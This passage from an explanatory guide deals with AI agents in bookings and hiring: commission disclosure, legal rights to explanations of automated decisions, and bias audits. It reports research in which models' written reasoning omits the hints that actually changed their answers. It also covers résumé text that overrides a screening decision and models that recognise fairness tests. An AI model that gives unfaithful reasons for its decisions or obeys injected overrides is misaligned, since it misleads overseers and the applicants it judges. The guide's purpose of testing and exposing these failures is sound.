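> **What the system searched:** It found 14 schools within 30 km of your home and compared prices and dates from the websites of nine. The other five blocked it. It did not check whether you could get a free or subsidised place, so ask your local employment office before you pay.
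>
> [Show all nine courses] [Book a course] [Do not book]

The poor version mentions a commission but does not connect it to the course it recommends. It also casts doubt on the cheaper courses without evidence, much as the chatbot in the book experiment did. The good version covers everything in the CMA's example and shows Ms Byrne that the provider earns €48 if she chooses the most expensive course and nothing if she chooses the cheapest.

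The provider's software should take the commissions from its own records and show them regardless of what the language model writes. It should repeat the amount in the final approval request, in case the user books a week later and has forgotten it. If she lets the agent book without asking, the agent should choose by a rule she has set, such as the lowest price, and report the commission afterwards.

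## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

Ms Byrne can ignore her own agent's advice, but she has no say in how Harbour Foods' agent ranks her. Suppose it interviews her and places her 212th out of 1,000. Claire Nolan, the recruiter, reads only the top 50 files, so nobody reads Ms Byrne's before she is rejected. An AI notice told her that software was asking the questions, but she needs to know what lowered her rank to challenge the result.

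### Who must explain what, and when

Some information the organisation has to volunteer, and some it has to give only if the person asks.

| Rule | Decisions covered | What the organisation must volunteer | What the person can request |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GDPR, Articles 13–15 and 22** | Software decides alone, with legal or similarly significant effects | When it collects the data: that software will decide, the logic involved and the likely consequences | An explanation of the actual decision, usually within a month; human intervention |
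| **EU AI Act, Articles 26(11) and 86** | A listed high-risk system decides or helps to decide | That it is using such a system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision; no set deadline |
| **Colorado SB 26-189** | An output materially influences a consequential decision | A notice before use; within 30 days of an adverse outcome, a description of the decision and the system's role | Details of the system and the data; correction of errors; human review where commercially reasonable |
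| **California automated-decision regulations** | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement | A notice before use | The logic and the outcome, within 45 days (90 with an extension); an opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions |
| **US credit law** | A lender refuses credit or worsens its terms | Usually within 30 days of a complete application: the specific main reasons, or notice of the right to ask for them | The reasons, if the lender has not given them; a free copy of any credit report it used |

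### Decisions that software makes alone

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a company may leave a significant decision about someone entirely to software only if this is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If none of these applies, explaining the decision does not make it lawful. Where a contract or consent is the basis, the person can give her own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

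The 950 people whose files Ms Nolan never opens, including Ms Byrne, can rely on the *SCHUFA* judgment, which treated a credit score as a decision in itself. According to the case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, the Court of Justice noted that the bank almost always refused a loan when the score was low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the rules on automated decisions would not have covered the score that determined it.

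*SCHUFA* did not settle how much a company has to explain, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out. The Court did so in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that makes such an assessment has to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Sending her the algorithm or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because she could not make sense of either.

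The word "actually" rules out a general description of how recruiting agents work, as well as a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. Such a reason is the main danger when a language model writes the explanation.

### Decisions in which a person takes part

Ms Nolan reads 50 files, invites 20 people and rejects the other 30 herself. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions probably do not help those 30, but Article 86 of the AI Act may. It covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, according to the European Commission's copy of the current text (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes systems for screening job applications, according to *Deployer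 obligations*, a guide from the Austrian regulator RTR.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR would cover the 950 and Article 86 would cover the 30. All of them must be told that such a system helps decide about them, under paragraph 11 of the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*.

It is unclear whether the 30 people can use Article 86 yet. The Act's amended timetable postpones Article 26 and the high-risk classification rules until December 2027 (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*). It does not postpone Article 86, which on a literal reading has applied since August 2026. An employer could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. That argument is strong, but answering 30 requests costs less than testing it in court.

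The scope of Article 86 is also unsettled. In November 2024 a Bulgarian court referred 17 questions to the Court of Justice in a dispute over unpaid phone bills, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025). The customer argues that Article 86 covers the software that calculated his charges. Annex III does not list phone billing, so the wording counts against his argument.

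BEUC, the European consumer organisation, asks in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) for guidelines telling deployers to explain decisions without being asked and to give reasons for any refusal to explain. It argues that an explanation should contain enough for the person to recognise a breach of the law and complain about it. A right "to obtain" an explanation suggests that the person has to ask for it, so guidelines alone may not be able to make deployers explain decisions unasked. But many rejected applicants will not know that they can ask.

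### Colorado, California and credit

Colorado's duties apply if an output "materially influences" a consequential decision, and ranking the applicants is enough for that. The law of the Colorado General Assembly does not count incidental or clerical uses, and it excludes several common tasks:

- **Customer-service triage.** An insurer's agent may sort enquiries into queues, as long as this does not materially influence who gets cover or on what terms.
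- **Product recommendations.** A bank's agent may suggest one credit card rather than another. Refusing someone the card is a different matter.
- **General chatbots.** The exclusion requires that nobody markets, configures or intends the chatbot for consequential decisions, and that an acceptable use policy prohibits such use.

If Ms Nolan pasted 50 CVs into a general chatbot and asked it to rank them, Harbour Foods could hardly rely on the last exclusion, because she would intend that use. The policy would mainly protect the chatbot's developer.

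A rejected job applicant in Denver receives the 30-day disclosure without asking. She can then request the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of data it used, as far as the developer has supplied this information. The statute does not expressly entitle her to the reasons for her rejection, although the 2024 Act it replaced would have required the principal ones. An employer might now need to say only, "We did not shortlist you. Software ranked the applicants, and a recruiter read the top 50," unless the rules that the attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027 require more. For decisions such as loans, Colorado's privacy law goes further and requires companies that profile people to disclose the logic of the profiling, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

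If a job applicant in California asks, the employer must explain the technology's logic so that she can understand how it processed her data to produce its output about her. The employer must also let her opt out of the automated decision, unless it offers an appeal to a person with the power to overturn the result. It need not offer an opt-out from hiring tools that only assess people's ability to do the job, if they work as intended and do not unlawfully discriminate.

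For decades, lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to state the specific principal reasons, and saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary says the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. If a credit report contributed, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets the applicant get a free copy and dispute errors. These duties apply whether a person or a program refused the loan, so no one has to establish how automated the decision was. Colorado accepts a single notice from lenders if it satisfies both state and federal rules. Colorado employers would be sending much more useful letters if the legislature had copied the credit rules for employers too.

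### Why the model's own reasons are not enough

The easiest way to explain Ms Byrne's rank is to ask the language model for its reasons, but nothing guarantees that the answer will describe the computation behind the ranking. The model will generate a new, fluent piece of text, perhaps stating that other applicants had more planning experience. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it names the factors that produced the output.

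Researchers usually use hints to test whether a model's stated reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is C", and select the cases where the answer changes to C. Then they check whether the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, mentions the hint.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a suggested answer, or a change in the order of the options, could influence a model's answer without any sign of this in its written reasoning (recounted in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, 2026). *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that newer reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before they answer, described the cues that influenced them much more reliably than the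 other models tested.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. Reasoning that left out the hints was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned them, so an employer should not assume that a detailed explanation gives the real reasons for a decision.

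*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted them better than its size did. Acknowledgements appeared, by a keyword count, in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, which are normally all an applicant would see.

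The exact percentages depend on how cases are classified. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Multiple-choice questions with planted hints are also very different from job applications, and today's best models may do better. However, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even without planted hints. For instance, a model gave the same answer to two questions that logically required opposite answers, and supported each with a different argument.

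Two studies from November 2026 suggest that the problem persists. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that less faithful answers tended to come with greater uncertainty, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. If that holds for hiring, applicants near the cut-off may get the least reliable reasons. It also found no consistent link between faithfulness and correctness, so a sensible ranking doesn't show that the stated reasons for it are true.

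*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) examined hiring. In one example, a request from someone inside the company changed the model's decision on a résumé from "reject" to "shortlist". The stated reason also changed, from the applicant lacking the required qualifications to having them, although the résumé was the same. Other manipulations changed the decision but not the reported evidence, and a recruiter could easily miss this.

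Tools that read a model's internal activity do not yet solve the problem either. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent three such tools and asked it to predict how the model would respond to edited prompts. The agent predicted no better with any of the tools than it did from reading the conversation alone.

The model's stated reasons still have a use. They are a cheap list of suspects, and Harbour Foods can test each one.

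### Four sounder methods

A company can make its decisions easier to explain by fixing the criteria in advance. Before any applications arrive, Harbour Foods writes down what the job requires and how many points each item is worth, say 40 for planning experience, 30 for stock software and 30 for shift scheduling. The agent scores each item separately, and ordinary software adds up the points. The company can then explain exactly how the scores produced the total. Young describes a related but stricter method, in which a model translates a question into program code and the code computes the answer, but that method does not extend to open-ended judgements.

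Somebody still has to explain each score, because a low mark for "planning experience" may partly reflect something else in the file. A vague criterion such as "reliability" makes this more likely. The criteria may also be poor. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) examines whether a system can pick the better candidate on job-relevant qualifications while ignoring irrelevant factors. A system can fail that test even if every score is perfectly explained.

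**The agent should log the evidence for each criterion.** For every score, it quotes the passage it relied on. Software checks that the passage appears in the application, then stores it with the score, the instructions and the model version. Ms Nolan can see at once if the agent read "2019" as "2015" or missed a certificate. The quotation shows that the evidence exists, but not that it determined the score. Deployers of high-risk systems will have to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, and Colorado requires compliance records to be kept for three years.

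Language models can produce different outputs from the same input, so the agent should assess the same application several times. If the results vary widely, chance played a part in the decision. Using the majority result reduces the role of chance but makes any systematic error more consistent.

In a counterfactual test, the company changes one detail of an application, runs it again and compares the results. Karvonen and colleagues give an example from programming. In 26 of 30 runs, a model misstated the range of numbers that a short program would produce. When they renamed two of the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 runs, so the original names had caused the error.

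This is the strongest of the four methods because it measures the fact's effect on the output, and it produces the kind of information the Court of Justice recommended in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. But it finds only the factors that somebody thought to test. If two facts are each enough to get an application rejected, removing only one will not change the result. The test must also use the output that determines the decision. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) had five models produce a salary estimate, a ranked list of job titles and a short rationale for matched versions of the same résumés, and the three outputs gave different results on bias. Harbour Foods should therefore test the rank, not the agent's written comments.

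### Testing Ms Byrne's application

Ms Byrne's CV has a 14-month gap between February 2021 and April 2022. The agent's comment on her application doesn't mention it, and attributes her rank to less planning experience than other applicants. With invented numbers, a test could go like this:

1. Harbour Foods recovers the application, the interview transcript, the instructions and the version of the model that it used at the time.
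2. It runs the unchanged application 50 times, keeping the other applicants' scores fixed, and counts how often she reaches the top 50.
3. It rewords one sentence without changing the meaning, to see how much trivial edits matter.
4. It adds two years of planning experience, which tests the agent's stated reason.
5. It restores her original experience and removes the gap.

| Version of the application | Runs in which she advances |
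|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12 of 50 (24%) |
| One sentence reworded | 13 of 50 (26%) |
| Two more years of planning experience | 16 of 50 (32%) |
| Career gap removed | 41 of 50 (82%) |

Removing the gap raises her chance of advancing by 58 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 42 to 74 points given fifty runs per version. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as changing a model's behaviour if it moved the rate by at least 50 points, and as not changing it if it moved the rate by 15 or less. By those thresholds, the gap affected the decision but her experience, the stated reason, did not, though 50 runs are too few to rule out a modest effect.

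Step 5 is difficult because closing the gap also changes other facts about her career. If the company extends one of her jobs, it gives her 14 months of extra experience. It could instead start her first job 14 months later, which keeps the total the same but makes her career begin later. It should try both edits and check that the results agree. It also has to remove any mention of the gap from the interview transcript.

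The first row also shows that Ms Byrne would have advanced about one time in four with the same application, so her rejection was partly bad luck. If the agent had used the majority result of five runs, her chance would have fallen from 24% to about 9%. The process would have been more consistent, but it would have wrongly rejected her more often for a gap, which is not among the company's criteria.

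Such tests are affordable. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a complete investigation, with 5 to 15 experiments, at about $1–2. Harbour Foods could therefore investigate all 980 unsuccessful applications for roughly $1,000 to $2,000, though long interview transcripts would cost more. Testing one applicant's case cannot show whether the agent disadvantages a whole group, and an innocent-looking reason can hide that kind of disadvantage.

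### A letter that explains and one that does not

Harbour Foods could write this to Ms Byrne:

> Dear Ms Byrne, we did not shortlist you for the warehouse planner job. An AI system interviewed and ranked all 1,000 applicants, and our recruiter read the top 50 applications. The system ranked you 212th, so no person read yours. The main cause we found for your lower rank is the gap in your CV between February 2021 and April 2022. We tested your application 50 times, and it reached the top 50 in 12 of the tests. When we removed the gap and kept your total experience the same, it reached the top 50 in 41 of 50 tests. A career gap is not one of our criteria and should not have counted against you. Claire Nolan will read your application herself by Friday, before we offer anyone the job. You do not need to ask for this. If a date is wrong, or you want to tell her anything first, you can call her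 on 01 555 0142. The system, version 4.2 of a recruiting agent from Quayside Software, used your CV, your application form and your interview answers. You can ask us for a copy of your data, and you can complain to the Data Protection Commission.

The letter reports what the company measured. The phrase "the main cause we found" is deliberately cautious, because a fact the company didn't test may also have mattered. Karvonen and colleagues similarly treat their measured results as reliable but assume that many of the explanations written from them are partly wrong.

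A failing letter might read:

> Dear Ms Byrne, Thank you for your interest in Harbour Foods! Our state-of-the-art AI carefully considered more than 200 factors in your application. Unfortunately, other candidates were a closer match. In particular, the AI noted that your planning experience was less extensive than theirs. As our selection technology is confidential, we are unable to provide further details. We wish you every success.

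The only specific reason given is the agent's own comment, which the test did not support. Ms Byrne might spend a year gaining planning experience that would barely have changed the result. She also does not learn which data the company used, and she has no way to object.

### A human review that can change the result

A review is of little use if the reviewer merely confirms the ranking. Colorado's definition is a good guide even for employers elsewhere. It requires the reviewer to have the training to review the decision and the authority to change it, to consider the available primary evidence, and not to default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the system's limits and the principal factors behind its output. The statute guarantees the principal factors to the reviewer but not to the applicant.

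Ms Nolan can guard against just agreeing with the agent by scoring the application on the company's criteria before she opens the agent's score. If a tenth of the 980 unsuccessful applicants ask for a review and each review takes ten minutes, the work will take about 16 hours. That is reasonable for an employer that saved more than four weeks by not reading interviews.

Timing matters more than the number of requests. Colorado allows 30 days for the disclosure and the GDPR normally allows a month for an answer, and someone else may have the job by then. Colorado also requires a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and an employer will argue that it isn't commercially reasonable to reopen a filled vacancy. Harbour Foods should therefore send its letters and finish the reviews before it makes an offer.

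In Colorado an applicant has a separate right to correct data, such as a wrong date, but this right doesn't cover an opinion, prediction or score. If the agent rated her "unlikely to stay", she can challenge that rating only through the review.

### Trade secrets

A single letter about a career gap reveals very little about Quayside Software's methods, though the company may object that these are valuable and that rivals could copy them from the explanations. That risk is real if a company has to publish its scoring formula, or if a competitor can submit hundreds of invented applicants and reconstruct the formula from the replies.

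Under the EU Court of Justice's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company that thinks an explanation would disclose a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The ruling also bars national laws that exclude access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. This procedure protects both sides, but it is slow. A job applicant who wins after a year gets the explanation long after the job has been filled.

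Colorado is more lenient with companies, which don't have to disclose trade secrets at all. A deployer that withholds information for this reason must tell the applicant, but no independent party checks the claim unless the attorney general decides to review it. California's regulations also protect trade secrets.

The employer may be unable to explain a decision because its supplier has told it too little. Colorado requires developers to give deployers the information they need for their disclosures, and to tell them if any is withheld. Outside Colorado, Harbour Foods should write these duties into its contract with Quayside, along with the right to rerun old applications on the version of the model that ranked them. Rerunning them will be impossible if Quayside replaces that version and deletes it.

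### Gaming

Employers also worry that applicants who know the rules will exploit them. If applicants learn that employment gaps count against them, they will date their jobs by year rather than by month to hide the gaps. The risk is more serious for lenders and insurers, because fraudsters could learn which details attract attention.

The law makes some allowance for the concern that explanations help people game decisions. Colorado doesn't require disclosures that would compromise fraud prevention, cybersecurity or anti-money-laundering programmes that the law requires. An ordinary ranking of job applicants is not such a programme. The GDPR has no general exception for gaming, but the authority or court that examines a company's claim of secrecy can take the company's interests into account.

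The harm done by gaming depends on the criterion. An applicant who learns that a job requires a forklift licence can respond only by getting one or lying, and the employer can ask to see the licence. If she can climb 150 places in a ranking by rewriting a paragraph, the criterion was measuring her writing rather than her ability, and keeping it secret would favour people who guess it or pay someone who has.

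Secrecy is also a weak defence against deliberate manipulation. *Can AI Judge You?* tested résumés that contained requests to override the decision, and recommends marking off the résumé text from the rest of the model's input. An employer can do that without hiding anything from honest applicants. It does have good reason to keep interview questions and the answer key secret while it is still using them. But it can still tell an applicant that her answers on shift scheduling scored 8 out of 30, and quote the answer that lost her the most points, without sending her the answer key.

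## Testing for bias and deciding what to publish

Harbour Foods told Ms Byrne that a career gap had lowered her rank. If women have such gaps more often than men, the agent may have turned down many other women for the same reason, and no single letter would show the pattern. To find out, the company has to compare outcomes for groups of applicants or test the agent with invented applicants. It also has to decide who may see the results.

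### Bias that simple tests miss

Researchers have long studied discrimination by sending employers fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name. If one group of names gets more replies, the names must be the cause. The same method works on language models. Early results looked reassuring, because telling the model not to discriminate removed most of the bias.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) made the test more like real hiring. The researchers told models to screen candidates, varied the race and sex that each résumé suggested, and included an instruction against bias in every prompt. Interview rates barely differed between groups when the prompt contained little else. When the researchers added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top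 10% of candidates, the rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men.

The gaps depended on details that an employer might change without much thought. When three commercial models answered only yes or no, a description of Meta's culture produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking the models to reason first removed the gaps, but adding the top-10% rule brought them back. An employer therefore has to repeat its bias tests whenever it rewrites its agent's instructions.

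The models' stated reasons did not reveal the bias. In one scenario, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either. Removing names did not eliminate the bias, because models also favoured anonymous applicants who belonged to the alumni network of a historically Black college.

Karvonen and Marks got better results by editing the models' internal activity. They measured the average difference in that activity between texts about different groups, then shifted the activity to the midpoint. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points. But it requires access to the model's internals, which an employer that rents a commercial model doesn't have.

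Newer models show smaller differences. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about jobs, loans and emergency care to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups found a difference that was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. They could rule out a ranking penalty larger than about 0.05 places in a list of four for hiring, but not for loans or emergency care. *Can AI Judge You?* likewise found little or no average name bias when models compared résumés with a clear job description, but warns that this does not make the models neutral.

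An employer also cannot predict which group a biased model will disadvantage. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which models ranked applicants with white-sounding names higher than those with Black-sounding names, the opposite of what Karvonen and Marks found.

### From single answers to agents

Most of this research tests one answer at a time, and even studies of agents often don't run one. For *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) collected 7,909 decisions from four models. They tested each invented profile under six names, which suggested a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. They also varied the instructions, telling the model to decide directly, reason first, simulate a debate between two reviewers, or say whether it wanted more information. Each test was still a single call to the model, and no tool ran.

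The scores differed between groups more consistently than chance would explain in 4 of the 34 combinations of model, task and instruction, all four in hiring. White men's names scored lowest in each, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest-scoring group. In one combination, the model advanced 50.0% of the white men and 64.6% of the Black women. The more agent-like instructions did not reliably increase the differences, though the study was too small to rule out an increase.

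Bias can also affect the advice people get from their own agents. Morla and colleagues cite a study by Haim and colleagues in which, across 42 prompts, the advice was least advantageous when the names used were associated with Black women. A user would find this bias as hard to notice as an agent that bargains badly.

Letting a candidate's agent answer an employer's agent can change which applicants advance. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (Gao and Jiang, 2026) compared a single model call with an exchange between the two agents, using 600 constructed pairs of résumés and jobs. With GPT-5.5, the exchange raised the share that advanced from 33.3% to 39.3%. It added 42 borderline applications but dropped six strong ones, so it did more than apply a lower standard. The study did not compare demographic groups, but its result means that an employer that finds no bias in a single call still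 knows little about what happens once Ms Byrne's agent answers the employer's.

Combining agents may also produce bias. Morla and colleagues describe a credit-scoring simulation by Madigan and colleagues in which the group of agents showed a bias that the researchers could not trace to any single agent.

### How to run a paired test

A paired test of an agent compares two applications that differ in one trait at every step, from the first email to the final rank. Harbour Foods could proceed as follows:

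1. **Write the applications.** They should range from strong to weak and contain nothing that suggests a group. Only then does the company add the trait, a separation that *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) also recommends. It should use many names for each group, so that one odd name doesn't decide the result.
2. **Copy the real system.** The test agent needs the same model, instructions, company description and tools as the real one, with the tools connected to dummy accounts so that it doesn't email real people.
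3. **Script the applicant.** A program answers the interview questions from a fixed list of facts, so that both versions of the applicant have the same history.
4. **Mix up the order.** Each pair should be spread among other applications, with either version first equally often.
5. **Run the same application twice.** This shows how much the agent's results vary when nothing has changed.

The company should compare more than the final score:

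| Stage | What to compare within each pair |
|---|---|
| Contact | Whether the agent wrote, how quickly, how many reminders it sent and which interview times it offered |
| Interview | The number and difficulty of the questions, and whether the agent asked for clarification or moved on |
| Research | What the agent looked up or asked others about the applicant |
| Summary | Which facts it left out, and whether its wording was warm or doubtful |
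| Ranking | The score, the rank and whether the applicant advanced |

The summary should have its own row because a later agent or a busy recruiter may read nothing else. *Bias in the Tails* looks for bias in such summaries and warns that averages can hide effects on the most extreme cases.

Step 4 matters because a model can often recognise a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four files that were identical except for the names, the models ranked all four equally every time. Asked in a separate session what the request was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also gave equal ranks when only a hobby differed, so the ties do not prove that they were hiding a preference. But equal ranks for identical files don't show how a model treats applicants of different quality. When the researchers varied the quality and balanced it across groups, the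 models described the request as a fairness test only 2% of the time.

Candidates gained 0.11 places from being listed first, an effect comparable to or larger than any demographic effect in the study. An employer that enters applications in alphabetical order may therefore favour a Ms Byrne over a Ms Young. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which tests 18 models with subtle cultural cues in anonymised résumés, makes each comparison twice, with the positions swapped.

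Suppose Harbour Foods runs 500 pairs, with a man's name on one version and a woman's on the other. In 470 pairs, both versions advance or neither does. In 16 only the man advances, and in 14 only the woman. Chance could easily produce that split. A split of 21 to 9 would be more worrying, because if names made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. The gap between men's and women's advancement rates would then be 2.4 percentage points, far smaller than the company could detect by comparing 1,000 real applicants.

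Comparing many groups at once can make random variation look like bias. Morla and colleagues admit that they made this mistake in an earlier draft. They compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups with the gap between two identical runs, and took a ratio of about 2.4 as evidence of bias. But the range of six random numbers is on average 2.25 times the difference between two, so nearly all of the apparent bias came from comparing six groups instead of two.

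### The impact ratio

A paired test uses invented applicants, so the company needs its own hiring results to see how real women and men fared. Suppose the agent advances 60 of 400 women and 120 of 600 men in another round of hiring. The women's selection rate is 15% and the men's is 20%. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, so for women it is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75.

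US agencies have used the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb for such ratios since 1978. A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that a selection method disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. Harbour Foods' agent fails this test. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the rule is not the legal standard for discrimination, and a company can fail it without breaking the law.

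The rule also ignores chance. To take account of it, divide the difference between the two rates by the amount it would typically vary if women and men had the same prospects:

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) ÷ √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the groups, and *p* is the rate for everyone together, which is 180 ÷ 1,000 = 18%. The result is 0.05 ÷ 0.0248, or about 2.0. By convention, a value above 1.96 is statistically significant. With a tenth of the applicants and the same rates, the picture changes:

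| | 1,000 applicants | 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Women who advance | 60 of 400 (15%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |
| Men who advance | 120 of 600 (20%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| *z* | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Probability of so large a gap by chance | About 4% | About 52% |
| Extra women needed to pass the four-fifths rule | 4 | 1 |

In the smaller round, one more successful woman would turn a fail into a pass. Even if women and men each had exactly an 18% chance of success, the company would fail the rule about 60% of the time with 100 applicants and about 10% of the time with 1,000. A small employer therefore learns almost nothing from a single pass or fail.

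Large groups create the opposite problem. If a company advances 17% of 4,000 women and 20% of 6,000 men, its ratio of 0.85 passes, but *z* is 3.8, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. A useful report therefore gives the ratio, the size of each group and the result of a significance test.

### Why the agent needs both tests

Harbour Foods now has two results that seem to conflict. Changing the name made no difference, yet women did worse than men. The career gap can explain both:

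| | Women who advance | Men who advance |
|---|---|---|
| No career gap | 52 of 240 (21.7%) | 117 of 540 (21.7%) |
| Career gap | 8 of 160 (5%) | 3 of 60 (5%) |
| Everyone | 60 of 400 (15%) | 120 of 600 (20%) |

The agent treats women and men with the same history alike. But 40% of the women have a gap, compared with 10% of the men, so penalising gaps lowers the women's overall rate. This agent would have passed an audit that only swapped names. The company can confirm the cause by testing another set of pairs that differ only in whether there is a gap.

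An unequal result may have a lawful explanation. If the job required a licence that fewer women held, the employer could defend the requirement by showing that the work needs it. A gap from years earlier is weak evidence of whether someone can plan a warehouse, so Harbour Foods would struggle to justify its unequal result.

### New York's published audits

New York City was the first place to make employers publish figures like these. City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring and promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. DCWP's *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) lists the two main duties: a bias audit within the year before an employer uses the tool, and a notice to candidates. An independent auditor must calculate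 selection rates and impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the employer must post a summary on its website. The employer must publish the ratios however low they are, but the law does not require it to stop using a tool with low ratios.

Few employers have posted audit reports or notices. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, was the first systematic search for them. According to Gerchick and colleagues, it found 13 distinct audit reports and 13 notices. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours on their own search, which ended in November 2024, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

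The other companies may not have broken the law, because each employer judges for itself whether its tool is covered. Under DCWP's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer can say that its recruiters treat the ranking as one factor among several, and an outsider cannot check. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the absence of an audit may mean a violation or an exemption.

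The published audits have problems too. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Several other features make the figures hard to trust:

- **Pooled data.** An employer may post an audit that combines several employers' data, and readers often cannot tell how much of it is the employer's own.
- **Invented data.** The law allows test data if there is too little real data. In some cases, auditors produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, which reveals nothing about the tool.
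- **Missing data.** Of the audits, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose another 100 people had applied to Harbour Foods without stating their sex. If all of them were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 12% to 32%, depending on how many advanced. At 12%, the women's impact ratio would be 0.60. At 32%, women would be the most selected group, and the men's ratio would be 0.63.
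- **The wrong cut-off.** For tools that give scores, the law compares how many people in each group score above the median. Suppose 190 of the 400 women and 310 of the 600 men do. The ratio is 0.92, which looks fine, although the ratio among those who actually advance is 0.75.

The law also leaves out age and disability, and it lets auditors omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Omitting small groups keeps meaningless ratios out of the tables, but the smallest groups may never appear. Pooling several years of one employer's data would be better than leaving them out.

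Weak enforcement has made these problems worse. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a December 2025 review by the state comptroller, who audits public agencies. DCWP had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, whereas the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff phoned the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. The agency has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. Employers face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

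Employers have little reason to publish poor audit results, because an applicant's lawyer can use a ratio of 0.75 against them. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider reviewing their existing audits with outside lawyers under privilege, which would help keep the findings confidential in a lawsuit. This advice is sensible, and it shows why a disclosure law without inspections mostly produces reports from companies that expect to look good.

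### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act focuses on preventing bias and requires companies to publish little. From December 2027, Quayside Software will have to examine the data it uses to train, validate and test the recruiting agent for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people the agent will assess. Quayside may be unable to inspect the data behind another company's language model, so testing the finished agent matters more. The Act sets no minimum impact ratio and does not require Quayside to publish the agent's ratio.

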